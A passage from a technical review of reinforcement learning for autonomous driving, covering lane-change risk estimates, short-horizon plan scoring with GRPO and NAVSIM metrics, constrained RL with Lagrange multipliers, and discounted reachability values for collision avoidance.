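DRIFT's figure in recorded human driving was 89%, compared with 82% for a field called RiskNet and 78% for one called EDRF. Each figure is based on that field's own risk values, so the comparison shows which field agrees best with drivers' choices, not which drivers were safest. DRIFT also adds risk near places where lanes merge, so a driver who changes lanes because the old lane is ending may appear to be choosing a safer place.

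The same measure could be applied to a trained policy, preferably with a risk field that was not used in its reward. It would still not account for the size of each reduction in risk or the danger of the manoeuvre, so a car that constantly changed lanes would score 100% if each change moved it to a position with slightly less risk.

### Time saved and risk added

To measure the time saved by a lane change, an evaluator has to know what would have happened if the car had stayed in its lane. A simulator can run both versions from the same moment. For whole drives, it is simpler to compare two policies on the same route in similar traffic.

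In an invented example, one policy makes 30 lane changes over 100 km and averages 92 km/h, while another makes 120 and averages 94 km/h. The first policy's rate of lane changing is about a third higher than that of the American commuters, and the second's is more than five times theirs. The drives take 3,913 and 3,830 seconds, so the second policy saves 83 seconds with 90 extra changes, or about 0.9 seconds per extra change.

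Whether this is worthwhile depends on the crash risk per change. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, the 90 extra changes cause one extra crash every 1,111 trips on average. Over those trips the policy saves about 26 hours.

| Crash risk per lane change | Distance per extra crash | Time saved over that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 11,000 km | 2.6 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 111,000 km | 26 hours |
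| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.1 million km | 257 hours |

In the top row, even a minor crash would probably take more time than the policy had saved. In the bottom row, the extra changes might be worthwhile if nearly all the crashes were scrapes, but not if many caused serious injuries.

The *100-Car* data give a rough estimate of the risk for human drivers. *Driver Behavior During Overtaking Maneuvers* counts 326,238 lane changes, and a report by NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, lists 3 crashes and 132 near-crashes involving lane changes. That is about one crash per 109,000 lane changes, close to the middle row. Because there were only three crashes, the true figure could plausibly be between one in 37,000 and one in 530,000. The two analyses may also cover different sets of drives. If the lane-change count left some out, the risk is lower than this estimate.

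Near-crashes were 44 times as common as crashes, at about one per 2,500 lane changes. To show with 95% confidence that a policy's near-crash rate is lower than that, an evaluator would need about 7,400 changes without a near-crash. Showing that its crash rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 changes without a crash. But a policy's near-crashes may become crashes more or less often than human drivers' do, so a low near-crash rate would not establish its crash risk.

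Applying one average risk to every lane change also hides differences between changes. A policy that makes 30 changes can choose the widest gaps and overtake only the slowest lorries. The next 90 changes will tend to save less time and use shorter gaps, though they may reduce the risk if they move the car away from danger. The evaluator should therefore estimate the risk of the extra changes separately instead of applying the average.

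### Whether frequent lane changing causes crashes

According to official US estimates from the early 2000s, lane-change crashes made up 4% to 10% of all crashes but only 0.5% to 1.5% of road deaths, so they were less deadly than average. At 22 changes per 100 km, 6.3 seconds per change and a speed of 90 km/h, a driver spends about 3.5% of the time changing lanes. Lane changing may therefore lead to somewhat more crashes per second than the rest of driving. This comparison is rough because the crash figures include kinds of road on which the commuters seldom drove.

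If drivers who change lanes often also crash more often, the lane changes may not be the cause. Impatient drivers may change lanes more and also follow too closely, as the aggressive driver did in the simulation by Mankowski and colleagues. Heavy traffic can affect the number of both lane changes and crashes. Drivers may also change lanes in response to a danger that already exists. NHTSA's report separates planned lane changes from unplanned ones, which presumably include swerves to avoid something. Drivers signalled in 85% of planned changes to the left but only 24% of unplanned ones.

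In *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes*, Yoo and Langari (2020) simulate drivers with a single setting for aggressiveness or inattentiveness, which influences how they choose lanes and how sharply they accelerate and steer. The proportions of crashes and near-crashes at different settings were broadly similar to those in the *100-Car* data. Yoo and Langari call this comparison qualitative and do not claim that it validates the model. In a model of this kind, making an aggressive driver change lanes less often would leave the harsh acceleration and steering unchanged.

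Simulation can isolate the effect of lane changes. An evaluator can keep the policy and traffic the same and raise only the minimum advantage required for a lane change, which MOBIL sets with a threshold. If crashes per kilometre fall along with lane changes, the extra lane changes were causing some of the crashes. If crashes stay level or rise, the policy may be following too closely, or the higher threshold may be stopping it from moving out of danger.

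## What happens when the reward covers a plan only a few seconds long?

Many recent policies that plan from camera images are rewarded for a single plan instead of a whole drive. Developers usually train such a policy to imitate human drivers, then have it propose several plans for one recorded scene, score each plan and make the better ones more likely. The score covers about four seconds, so a crash after that affects training only if the plan already contains a sign of it.

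### Several plans for one scene

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which driving researchers borrowed from the training of language models. *FocusDrive* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version. Its policy is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. The model receives a front-camera image, a navigation command and the car's speed and acceleration. It may first name an object to watch. It then describes what the car should do and lists eight future positions, half a second apart.

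The policy produces a group of plans for the same scene, and a program gives each plan i a reward rᵢ. GRPO then calculates the plan's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes plans with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A penalty also keeps the policy close to the version that learned from human drivers, so it keeps some of their foresight.

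Each training example is a one-step choice in which the policy receives a scene, chooses a plan and gets one reward. The next example is another recorded scene rather than a state the plan led to. The return Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … therefore has only its first term, which γ doesn't multiply, so training at γ = 0.7 or γ = 0.99 would give the same policy. GRPO also has no value function to estimate what happens after the plan ends.

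The horizon is therefore the length of the scored plan, with an abrupt cutoff at the end. A crash after 3.9 seconds counts in full, while one after 5.5 seconds may not count at all. With CaRL's discount factor and time step, the first crash would keep 68% of its weight and the second 58%.

### What the plan score measures

FocusDrive's reward is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) of NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives. A simulator moves the car along its plan for four seconds in replayed traffic that does not react to it. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HAD*, give the general form of the score, a product of penalty terms and a weighted average. With the usual weights it is

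PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC stands for no collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. Each term lies between 0 and 1, and the score is zero if NC or DAC is zero. Papers usually multiply the result by 100. With the human drivers' values from the table by Yao and colleagues (87.5 for progress, 99.9 for comfort and 100 for everything else), the formula gives 94.8, which matches the score in the table.

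The extended score, EPDMS, multiplies in two more terms, for driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights, and adds lane keeping and "extended comfort" to the weighted average. Extended comfort compares a policy's successive plans and falls if they differ too much. PDMS, which lacks this term, can give full marks to a policy that plans a smooth move to the left and then, a moment later, a smooth move to the right. EvaDrive, another system trained by reinforcement learning, scored 96.6 for progress but only 55.9 for extended comfort, compared with 90.1 for human drivers.

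EPDMS totals from different papers are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues and Yao and colleagues list the same nine sub-scores for TransFuser, an older system that learned by imitation, but give totals of 84.0 and 76.7, respectively.

### A perfect score before a crash

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second and a broken-down lorry is 160 metres ahead, with traffic on both sides. One plan keeps that speed and another brakes gently. Assume both are comfortable, progress is the distance covered divided by 120 metres, and the TTC term requires a time to collision of at least one second throughout the plan.

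| After four seconds | Holds 30 m/s | Brakes at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered | 120 m | 96 m |
| Speed | 30 m/s | 18 m/s |
| Gap to the lorry | 40 m | 64 m |
| Time to collision | 1.3 s | 3.6 s |
| PDMS (0 to 1) | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Distance needed to stop at 6 m/s² | 75 m | 27 m |

The plan that keeps the speed constant scores higher, but it ends in an inevitable collision state. Even if the car then brakes as hard as it can, it hits the lorry at about 20 metres per second (74 km/h).

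GRPO can amplify this small difference in score because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which removes the size of the gap. If half the plans in a group hold their speed and half brake, their advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages would be the same in a second group where half the plans scored 1 and the other half crashed and scored 0. A gain of 0.08 points from faster progress in the first group therefore changes the policy as strongly as avoiding a crash would in the second.

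Training also never puts the policy where its plan leads, which is 40 metres from the lorry at full speed. Each scene starts where a human driver had taken the car, and most humans would have braked earlier.

### Renewing the plan

The main defence of short plans is that the car makes a new plan several times a second and drives only the first part of each.

In the example, this is enough to prevent the crash. After a third of a second, the lorry is 150 metres away, and a plan in which the car holds its speed is about to fail the TTC test. The plan's score then falls to 7/12, or 0.58, so gentle braking scores better. The car still has just enough room to stop at 3 m/s².

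The same reasoning gives a limit. Four seconds of driving plus one second of TTC cover a distance of 5v at speed v. The car needs v²/2a to stop with braking a, so new plans come in time only if

v² / 2a ≤ 5v, or v ≤ 10a

With braking of 6 m/s², the limit is 60 m/s, far above any normal speed. On snow, where the car might brake at only 2 m/s², the limit is 20 m/s (72 km/h). At 30 m/s on snow, the car needs 225 metres to stop, but the lorry does not affect the score until it is 150 metres away. Any reaction delay lowers the limit.

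A stationary obstacle is an easy case because braking is enough. Passing a moving lorry takes about 20 seconds, so a score that covers only four seconds can't show whether pulling out ends better than staying behind. If the car pulls out and gets stuck beside the lorry, it can replan, but only from the options that remain.

New plans may also repeat the same mistake. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested UniAD, a camera-based policy trained by imitation, in a simulator where its own driving determined what it saw next, and found noticeable errors in its plans even over short periods. They argue that such errors take the car into unfamiliar situations, where it makes more errors, and that planning more often over a shorter time does not necessarily help. They do not report a test that varies only the planning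 rate.

Extended comfort partly addresses this problem by discouraging inconsistency between successive plans. But a policy that consistently heads for the lorry can still get full marks for extended comfort.

### Results with plan scores as rewards

Liu and colleagues tested their policy on 12,146 NAVSIM scenes before and after GRPO training.

| Measure | After imitation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
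| PDMS | 88.9 | 91.1 |
| No collision | 98.7 | 99.3 |
| Stays on the drivable area | 96.8 | 98.8 |
| Time to collision | 95.5 | 97.7 |
| EPDMS | 89.1 | 91.1 |
| Lane keeping | 97.8 | 97.1 |
| Extended comfort | 87.5 | 87.2 |

The safety terms in the reward all improved, while lane keeping and extended comfort, which the reward left out, fell slightly. Both declines are small enough to be chance, though they are also expected when training maximises a score that omits these measures. The test covers the same four seconds as the reward, so it cannot show whether the cars were in a better position afterwards.

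Yao and colleagues compared several rewards for HAD, a planner that picks a rough route and then refines it. Their own method, which they call metric-decoupled, compares plans on each measure separately before combining the results, so that larger differences in safety, for example, do not mask a difference in comfort.

| Reward | EPDMS | Progress | Extended comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the human's path | 62.6 | 88.7 | 3.9 |
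| PDMS as one number | 87.8 | 88.1 | 84.5 |
| Closeness and PDMS | 86.9 | 88.0 | 80.8 |
| Separate measures | 88.6 | 87.4 | 86.2 |

Using the measures as separate rewards scored 0.8 points higher than using PDMS as a single number. Extended comfort rose most, and progress fell slightly. The paper gives one result for each reward, so part of the difference may be chance. Both rewards cover the same few seconds, so the gain comes from using a short reward better and doesn't show what a longer one would do.

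HAD also shows that scoring only a short plan can make training faster. A plan's score depends only on the scene and the plan, so Yao and colleagues calculated scores for 8,192 standard plans in advance. During training, they gave each new plan the score of the closest standard plan. This cut the time per score from 0.24 to 0.004 seconds and total training time from 64.4 to 13.6 hours. The shortcut would not work for a reward that depended on the next ten seconds of driving, because that reward would also depend on the policy's later decisions.

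A camera-only version of HAD scored 89.9 on PDMS. In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that creates camera images from reconstructed real scenes, it completed only 47.5% of the route on average, though the next-best system in the comparison completed 42.6%. The short plans are only one possible cause of the gap between HAD's two results. HUGSIM's images differ from real ones, and its hardest scenarios include vehicles programmed to interfere with the car's path. In the easy scenarios, HAD completed 77% of the route.

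### Plans that stop short of the pedestrian

A policy can also avoid collisions during a short test by not driving far enough to reach anyone. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six published policies for this. They gave each policy recorded street scenes, both as filmed and with a pedestrian edited out. If the policy takes the pedestrian into account, its plans for the two versions should differ.

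In 787 combinations of policy, scene and speed, the plan made with the pedestrian removed from the image came within a metre of where the pedestrian went. Yang and colleagues counted a response as genuine avoidance if restoring the pedestrian moved the plan by at least half a metre and increased the clearance by at least as much. Only 15 of the 787 (1.9%) met this standard. For every policy, the median change in planned distance was at most 8 centimetres.

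The next table comes from a second set of recordings, with the car's speed set to 8 metres per second. It gives planned distance relative to the human driver's.

| Policy | Planned distance | Collisions, pedestrian visible | Collisions, pedestrian removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 32.1% | 29.8% |
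| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 40.5% | 36.6% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that collisions are linked to how far a policy plans to drive, not to what it perceives. They measure planned distance as the metres covered in 2.5 seconds, the period that all six plans share, rather than as the length of the planning horizon. The link is fairly loose. AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 plan similar distances, but AutoVLA has almost three times as many collisions. With the pedestrian visible, the rank correlation between planned distance and collisions is 0.77, based on only six policies.

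The result still shows a weakness of scoring only a few seconds of driving. A plan that ends before the car reaches the pedestrian gets full marks for avoiding a collision and loses only some of its marks for progress, even if the policy ignored the pedestrian. On a real street, the car would keep going and reach the crossing a few seconds later.

The test does not show whether GRPO causes this behaviour. DiffusionDriveV2 and AutoVLA were both trained with GRPO, but DiffusionDriveV2 had the lowest collision rate and AutoVLA the second-highest. DiffusionDriveV2 was also the only policy with lidar. SimLingo learned to drive in a simulator, so its poor result may be partly due to the real images. Because the test is open-loop, no policy could correct its plan. There would have been little time to do so, since most of the pedestrians in the second set were 5 to 12 metres away, and a car at 8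 metres per second covers 12 metres in 1.5 seconds.

Average scores can hide such differences. AutoVLA had the highest EPDMS of the six policies over 783 scenes in Singapore, but came fifth in the 246 scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path.

### Short and long tests

Closed-loop tests let a car's mistakes affect what happens next, but many of them are short too. Bench2Drive has 220 short routes in CARLA. Longest6 v2, on which CaRL scored 64, has routes about ten times as long. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) reports driving scores on both benchmarks.

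We should expect some drop from length alone, because each infraction multiplies the driving score by a factor below 1. If a long route is like ten short ones and infractions are independent, a score of 0.85 on a short route becomes 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20, on the long one. The third column applies this calculation to each system.

| System | Bench2Drive | Expected on a route ten times as long | Longest6 v2 |
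|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite (rule-based, with exact positions) | 97.0 | 74 | 73 |
| RoG-DAgger | 90.3 | 36 | 44 |
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 24 | 7 |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 20 | 22 |
| TransFuser++ | 84.2 | 18 | 23 |

For most systems, the simple calculation comes close to the actual score. SimLingo's fall from 85 to 22 is therefore weak evidence that it plans too short a distance ahead. A policy with perfect foresight and the same rate of infractions per kilometre would fall about as far. HiP-AD did much worse than the calculation predicted, so something about the long routes seems to have caused it extra trouble, but the scores aren't enough to tell what. Besides having longer routes, Longest6 v2 also has a different mix of situations and an extra penalty for driving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic.

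In a similar but more extreme case, Jaeger and colleagues estimate that a policy that succeeds in 84% of individual scenarios would have a driving score of about 0.6 out of 100 on a route with 90 of them. It would fail in about 14 scenarios. If each failure multiplies the score by 0.7, a plausible average penalty, the result is 0.7^14.4, or about 0.006 of the full score. To score 50, the policy could fail only about twice, which requires a success rate of nearly 98%. A success rate that seems respectable in short tests can therefore be far too low for a long drive.

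RoG-DAgger raised SimLingo's score on the long routes from 22 to 44 without using a reward that covers a longer plan. Zhong and colleagues found that SimLingo's training data contained few near-collisions, although the policy's own driving often led to them. They let the policy drive in CARLA and recorded what a rule-based expert would do in the situations it got into. The expert took over after an infraction in some runs and near the "point of no return" in others, which is the last moment when a search could still find a plan without a collision.

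Zhong and colleagues then trained the policy to imitate about 51,000 of these examples, mixed with the original data. When they left out the examples from just before an infraction and trained only on what the expert did after taking over, the policy successfully completed 68.0% of Bench2Drive routes instead of 73.5%. They also replaced SimLingo's language model with a newer one, which they say performed about as well in early tests.

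These results suggest that a policy with short plans can improve a lot if it learns from the situations its own plans create. GRPO on recorded scenes does not provide those situations.

### Training on whole drives

*MindDrive* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy with rewards from complete drives in CARLA. A language model chooses among seven speed commands and six direction commands, and a second version of the model turns the chosen commands into a path. The policy earns +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation, or leaving the route. Any of these failures ends the drive. Training uses PPO with discounting, so the horizon extends beyond the current plan.

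| Model size | Training | Driving score | Successful routes | Distance from the human's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | Imitation | 75.9 | 49.3% | 0.69 m |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Imitation, then whole drives | 78.0 | 55.1% | 0.69 m |
| 3 billion parameters | Imitation | 75.8 | 50.7% | 0.66 m |
| 3 billion parameters | Imitation, then whole drives | 80.6 | 58.3% | 0.66 m |

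Both models succeeded on more Bench2Drive routes after this training. Their average distance from the human's path over two seconds, an open-loop measure, did not change, so this measure alone would not have shown the improvement.

Whole-drive training was sensitive to the number of passes through the collected drives. After one pass, the smaller model performed worse than the imitation version, which Fu and colleagues attribute to an inaccurate value function. Two passes gave the results above, but with more, the success rate fell to 45.1%, below its starting level. GRPO on plan scores avoids the problem of an inaccurate value function because it doesn't learn one.

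Fu and colleagues could not use GRPO for whole drives because it needs several attempts from exactly the same starting point, and they found it hard to synchronise several copies of CARLA. They also did not train the same policy on plan scores, so their results show that whole-drive rewards can improve on imitation, but not that they work better than PDMS.

Lin and colleagues kept the short plans and added an estimate of what follows them. They simulated many variations of recorded drives and trained a value model to predict the total reward over several future steps, with separate estimates for following the route, staying near the recorded path, avoiding collisions and driving at a suitable speed. At each decision, another network generates 20 adjusted versions of UniAD's plan, and the car follows the one with the highest estimated value.

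In 70 HUGSIM scenes that the new networks had not trained on, UniAD's overall score rose from 22.2 to 60.9 out of 100. The score was also 60.9 without the network that adjusts the plans, so the value model seems to account for most of the gain. Removing the collision estimate as well barely changed the score in these ordinary scenes, which fell to 60.8. But in ten scenes where another vehicle deliberately got in the way, the full system scored 70.4 and the system without either part scored 39.2. Testing only in ordinary traffic would have made the collision estimate look unnecessary.

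Lin and colleagues also found that the system drove better after training on longer simulated drives. This is the most direct evidence here for looking further ahead, although longer drives also supply more training data. The large improvement over UniAD could also have come from training the value model in the same simulator used for the test, while UniAD had learned from real recordings.

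## Can safety limits do the work of a long horizon?

A value estimate can account for danger beyond the end of a short plan, but it usually combines danger and progress into one number, so enough progress can outweigh the danger. Other methods treat safety as a separate limit and maximise reward only among choices that respect it. If the limit covers danger far enough ahead, the reward may not need a long horizon.

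### A limit on expected cost

Constrained reinforcement learning gives the policy the usual reward and a separate cost, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, J_r, among those whose expected total cost, J_c, is at most a limit d. The designer chooses how many crashes are acceptable instead of setting a penalty for each one.

According to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a work on motion planning for cars, the most common way to solve this problem is the Lagrangian approach. It combines the two quantities:

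L = J_r − λ × (J_c − d)

The Lagrange multiplier, λ, is a penalty per unit of cost that the algorithm adjusts during training. The algorithm alternates between holding λ fixed while it changes the policy to increase L, and changing λ in proportion to J_c − d, without letting it fall below zero. The penalty therefore rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is within it.

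Suppose a policy that pulls out into short gaps earns 100 points per drive and crashes in 2% of drives, while one that waits for long gaps earns 99 points and crashes in 0.5%. The limit is 1%. When λ is 0, the short-gap policy scores higher. Its crash rate is one percentage point above the limit, which we can assume raises λ by 10 per round. The long-gap policy scores higher once λ exceeds 1/0.015, or about 67, so training switches to it when λ reaches 70. The crash rate is then half a percentage point below the limit, so λ falls by 5 to 65 and training switches back. From then on, training uses the short-gap policy in one round out of three. The crash rate averages exactly 1%, but if training stops in a short-gap round, the finished policy crashes in 2% of drives.

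Real policies change more gradually, but they oscillate too. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) describes this in simulated lane changes, overtaking and intersections. When the policy violated the limit, λ grew quickly and magnified the policy updates, which made training unstable. The study used only one random seed. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the oscillation to sensitive settings and the delay before λ responds. Their rule for adjusting λ reduced safety violations by up to 74% in their experiments.

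A single limit for the whole drive also doesn't ensure that each step is safe. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can violate a constraint at particular steps while its total cost stays below the limit. Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC), which *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes, replaces the single λ with a network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state. The multiplier can then be high beside the lorry and zero on an empty road.

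### Late crashes under a discounted limit

With λ fixed, maximising L is the same as subtracting a penalty of λ from the reward for each unit of cost. If the algorithm discounts costs, late crashes lose weight just as they do with an ordinary penalty. Adjusting λ automatically does not help, because λ rises only when the discounted cost exceeds the limit, and heavily discounted crashes add too little to push it over.

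Suppose a crash has a cost of 1, the limit on discounted cost is 0.01, and each step lasts one second. The limit then allows the crash probabilities below, although the designer may read it as a 1% limit on crashes.

| Time of crash | Allowed at γ = 0.7 | Allowed at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 s | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| 10 s | 35% | 1.1% |
| 20 s | 100% | 1.2% |

Even at γ = 0.99, a limit that applies from the start of the drive allows a crash that is certain to happen, as long as it happens after about 7 minutes and 40 seconds. In practice, the algorithm also estimates the cost from later states, so the policy can still learn to brake in the last seconds before impact.

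The designer can give costs their own discount factor, so the reward can keep a short horizon. If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the drive, the expected undiscounted sum of costs is the probability of a crash, and a limit of 0.01 allows a 1% chance of a crash per drive. This moves the difficulty of a long horizon to the cost estimate, which still has to connect a crash to decisions made many steps earlier.

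### LSTC and its five-step check

*Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses two limits meant to cover near and distant danger. The long-term limit caps the discounted cost, with γ = 0.99, the same value as for the reward. The cost is 1 for a collision or for leaving the lane. For the short-term limit, a second network estimates whether the car's next five steps stay within safe states, which the designers define by rules for speed, time to collision and heading. Each limit has its own multiplier.

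If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, five steps cover half a second. The car travels 11 metres in that time at its top speed of 80 km/h, but it needs 41 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s². Most of the short-term limit's advance warning must therefore come from the time-to-collision rule. The published training rule for the second network also has a gap. The network should output zero or less for a safe path and more than zero for an unsafe one, but the training rule assigns no error to a network that always outputs exactly zero, which would classify every path as safe.

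Hu and colleagues trained the system on 20 random road maps in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and tested it on 20 others. PPO had no safety limit.

| Method | Safety limit | Reached destination | Cost per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 71% | 15.3 |
| Safety layer | Corrects each action using the predicted next cost | 73% | 12.9 |
| TD3-Lagrangian | One multiplier | 74% | 9.2 |
| FAC | A multiplier for each state | 68% | 3.3 |
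| PPO-Lagrangian | One multiplier | 63% | 2.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | One multiplier | 27% | 1.6 |
| LSTC | Two multipliers | 91% | 1.3 |

A greedy safety limit may achieve little. The safety layer, for example, makes the smallest change to an action that keeps the predicted cost of the next step below a threshold, so it cannot help once a crash is inevitable. Its cost was only slightly lower than PPO's.

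Some of the methods made measurably less progress. Adding a cost limit to PPO cut the cost by more than 80%, but the car reached its destination 8 percentage points less often. TRPO-Lagrangian completed barely a quarter of its drives. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of balancing two objectives.

LSTC did better on both measures. PPO-Lagrangian is roughly LSTC without the five-step check, so the comparison suggests that the check helped. But the paper does not test LSTC without the check, and the two systems may use different settings. The difference in cost between LSTC and TRPO-Lagrangian, though in LSTC's favor, is also much smaller than the variation between groups of test drives. None of these policies was close to safe, at 1.3 cost points per drive.

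Separate tests of 50 drives each compared LSTC with EPO, which replaces the learned multipliers with a fixed one. On a sharp left turn, EPO succeeded in 52% of drives, compared with 100% for LSTC and for plain PPO. The EPO car often left its lane to avoid other vehicles, while the LSTC car mostly stayed in the middle lane. LSTC had slightly higher costs than EPO at roundabouts and intersections, where other vehicles ran into its car while it waited to give way.

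### The worst margin instead of a sum

A cost limit still adds up events. Reachability analysis works with the worst moment of a drive instead. The designer defines a safety margin l(s) for each state, positive when the car is safe and negative in a collision. The value of a state is the smallest margin the car will meet from then on if it drives as safely as it can:

V(s) = min{l(s), max over actions of V(next state)}

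If V is negative, a collision is inevitable. Faster progress cannot make up for it, because progress does not enter the equation.

Exact methods for solving such equations divide the possible states into a grid and become impractical beyond about five variables. Describing a car in traffic takes many more. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) showed in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* how to learn the value from experience, and tested the method on simulated systems with up to 18 variables.

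The equation above does not suit learning by repeated updates. Suppose a car can stay parked forever with a margin of 10, but the network's first estimate of the value is −5. The update gives min{10, −5}, which is −5 again, so the error never goes away. Fisac and colleagues therefore added a discount factor. This is their safety Bellman equation:

V(s) = (1 − γ) × l(s) + γ × min{l(s), max over actions of V(next state)}

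At γ = 0.9, the parked car's estimate goes from −5 to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5, then to −2.15, and gradually approaches 10. Each update multiplies the error by γ.

But the discount also changes the answer. Suppose a car is sliding on ice towards the broken-down lorry at 30 metres per second, and neither braking nor steering has any effect. It is 60 metres away, then 30 metres a second later, and then it hits the lorry. The margin is the gap in metres, or −10 for the impact. The equation gives:

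V(impact) = −10

V(30 m) = (1 − γ) × 30 + γ × (−10)

V(60 m) = (1 − γ) × 60 + γ × V(30 m)

| γ | 60 m away | 30 m away | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 19.4 | 2.0 | −10 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | −6.0 | −10 |
| 0.99 | −8.9 | −9.6 | −10 |
| 1 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The crash is certain in every row, yet at γ = 0.7 both of the earlier states have positive values and count as safe. At γ = 0.9 the state two seconds before the impact still does. (If the car could steer into a free lane with a lasting margin of 20 metres when it is 60 metres away, the maximum would select that action, and the value at γ = 0.99 would be 20.4.)

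Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, interpret γ as the chance that the episode continues after each step. At γ = 0.9, the sliding car's drive has a 10% chance of ending at 60 metres, a 9% chance of ending at 30 metres and an 81% chance of ending in a crash. The average worst margin is 6 + 2.7 − 8.1 = 0.6, as in the table. So the safety value is myopic in much the same way as a discounted return. If the margin stays at 10 until the crash and the crash counts as −10, the value is negative only when the crash is less than about 0.69 effective horizons away, or 6.9 seconds with γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds.

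This is why designers raise γ towards 1 during training. A low γ removes the large initial errors quickly, and a high one then brings the boundary between safe and unsafe states close to its true position. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that learning is more stable with a low γ but more accurate with a high one, and that this kind of update passes information about a violation back only one step at a time. The paper's method takes the worst margin over a random number of observed steps, 100 on average in the main setting, and only sometimes includes the learned estimate at the end. It estimated safety more accurately than the one-step method for humanoid robots, but the paper does not test it on cars.

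Hsu and colleagues found a way to make discounting err on the side of caution. In their version, the vehicle has to reach a target as well as avoid collisions. An episode that ends at random before the vehicle arrives counts as a failure, so discounting makes states look less safe rather than more. They prove that every state their exact solution accepts is safe, a guarantee the 2019 equation lacks. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the discounting in the 2019 method ad hoc, and *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes an update that converges without moving the safety boundary.

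### What γ = 1 loses

Even if learning were stable, a value with γ = 1 would leave out useful information about how soon the danger will come. In the last row of the table, the car has the same value two seconds before the impact, one second before it and at the impact itself. Similarly, if the tightest moment on a safe drive is passing a parked van with half a metre to spare, every earlier state has a value of 0.5, however far away the van is.

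*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) describes a system that monitors a robot arm trained by imitation to pick up objects. The system scores how well the camera sees the object, how familiar the image is and how good the grip would be, then estimates the lowest combined score the arm will reach. If the estimate is negative, the system adjusts the arm's next action to raise it, which requires an estimate that differs between actions. Ahmed and Begum use γ = 0.99 because, they argue, the estimate at γ = 1 could not separate states near the boundary from clearly safe ones.

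They state this without reporting a run at γ = 1, and changing γ from 0.95 to 0.99 barely affected how well the system detected failures. A γ below 1 was also not enough to make the estimates useful for recovery. From 200 unsafe starting points, the system recovered in 20% of cases with a plain network, in 35% when they forced the network's output to vary smoothly, and in 100% after they added a training term that makes the estimate peak at the demonstrated actions.

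TAIL-Safe also discounts differently. Its rule is

Q = min{h, γ × Q(next step)}

where h is the present score. It doesn't mix the present score into a bad future one, and multiplying by γ never turns a negative number positive. If failure scores −1, a failure 100 steps away has a value of −0.37 at γ = 0.99. The warning is weaker but still has the right sign. At γ = 0.7, a failure only 20 steps away would have a value of −0.0008, which a small error in the network could turn positive.

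### A reachability value as the cost

In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to steer round an obstacle on a slippery road. Like the earlier LSTC, their system combines a limit on discounted cost with a forward-looking safety check, but it builds the check into the cost itself.

They define a margin that covers both the distance to the obstacle and the car's stability, since a car that avoids the obstacle may still spin. They then use the discounted equation to learn a reachability value for this margin from recordings of a real car in extreme manoeuvres. The cost is zero while this value indicates that the car can stay safe, and it rises towards 1 after the car leaves the safe region. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit. To reduce oscillation, its update responds to the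 present violation, the accumulated violation and the trend.

Costs therefore begin when safety is lost, before the impact. In the earlier example, a car drives at a broken-down lorry from 150 metres away. At γ = 0.7 per second, a cost at the impact keeps 17% of its weight, while a cost at the last point where the car could brake in time, 2.5 seconds before impact, keeps 41%. The adaptive-horizon system described earlier also trains under a limit on predicted future danger.

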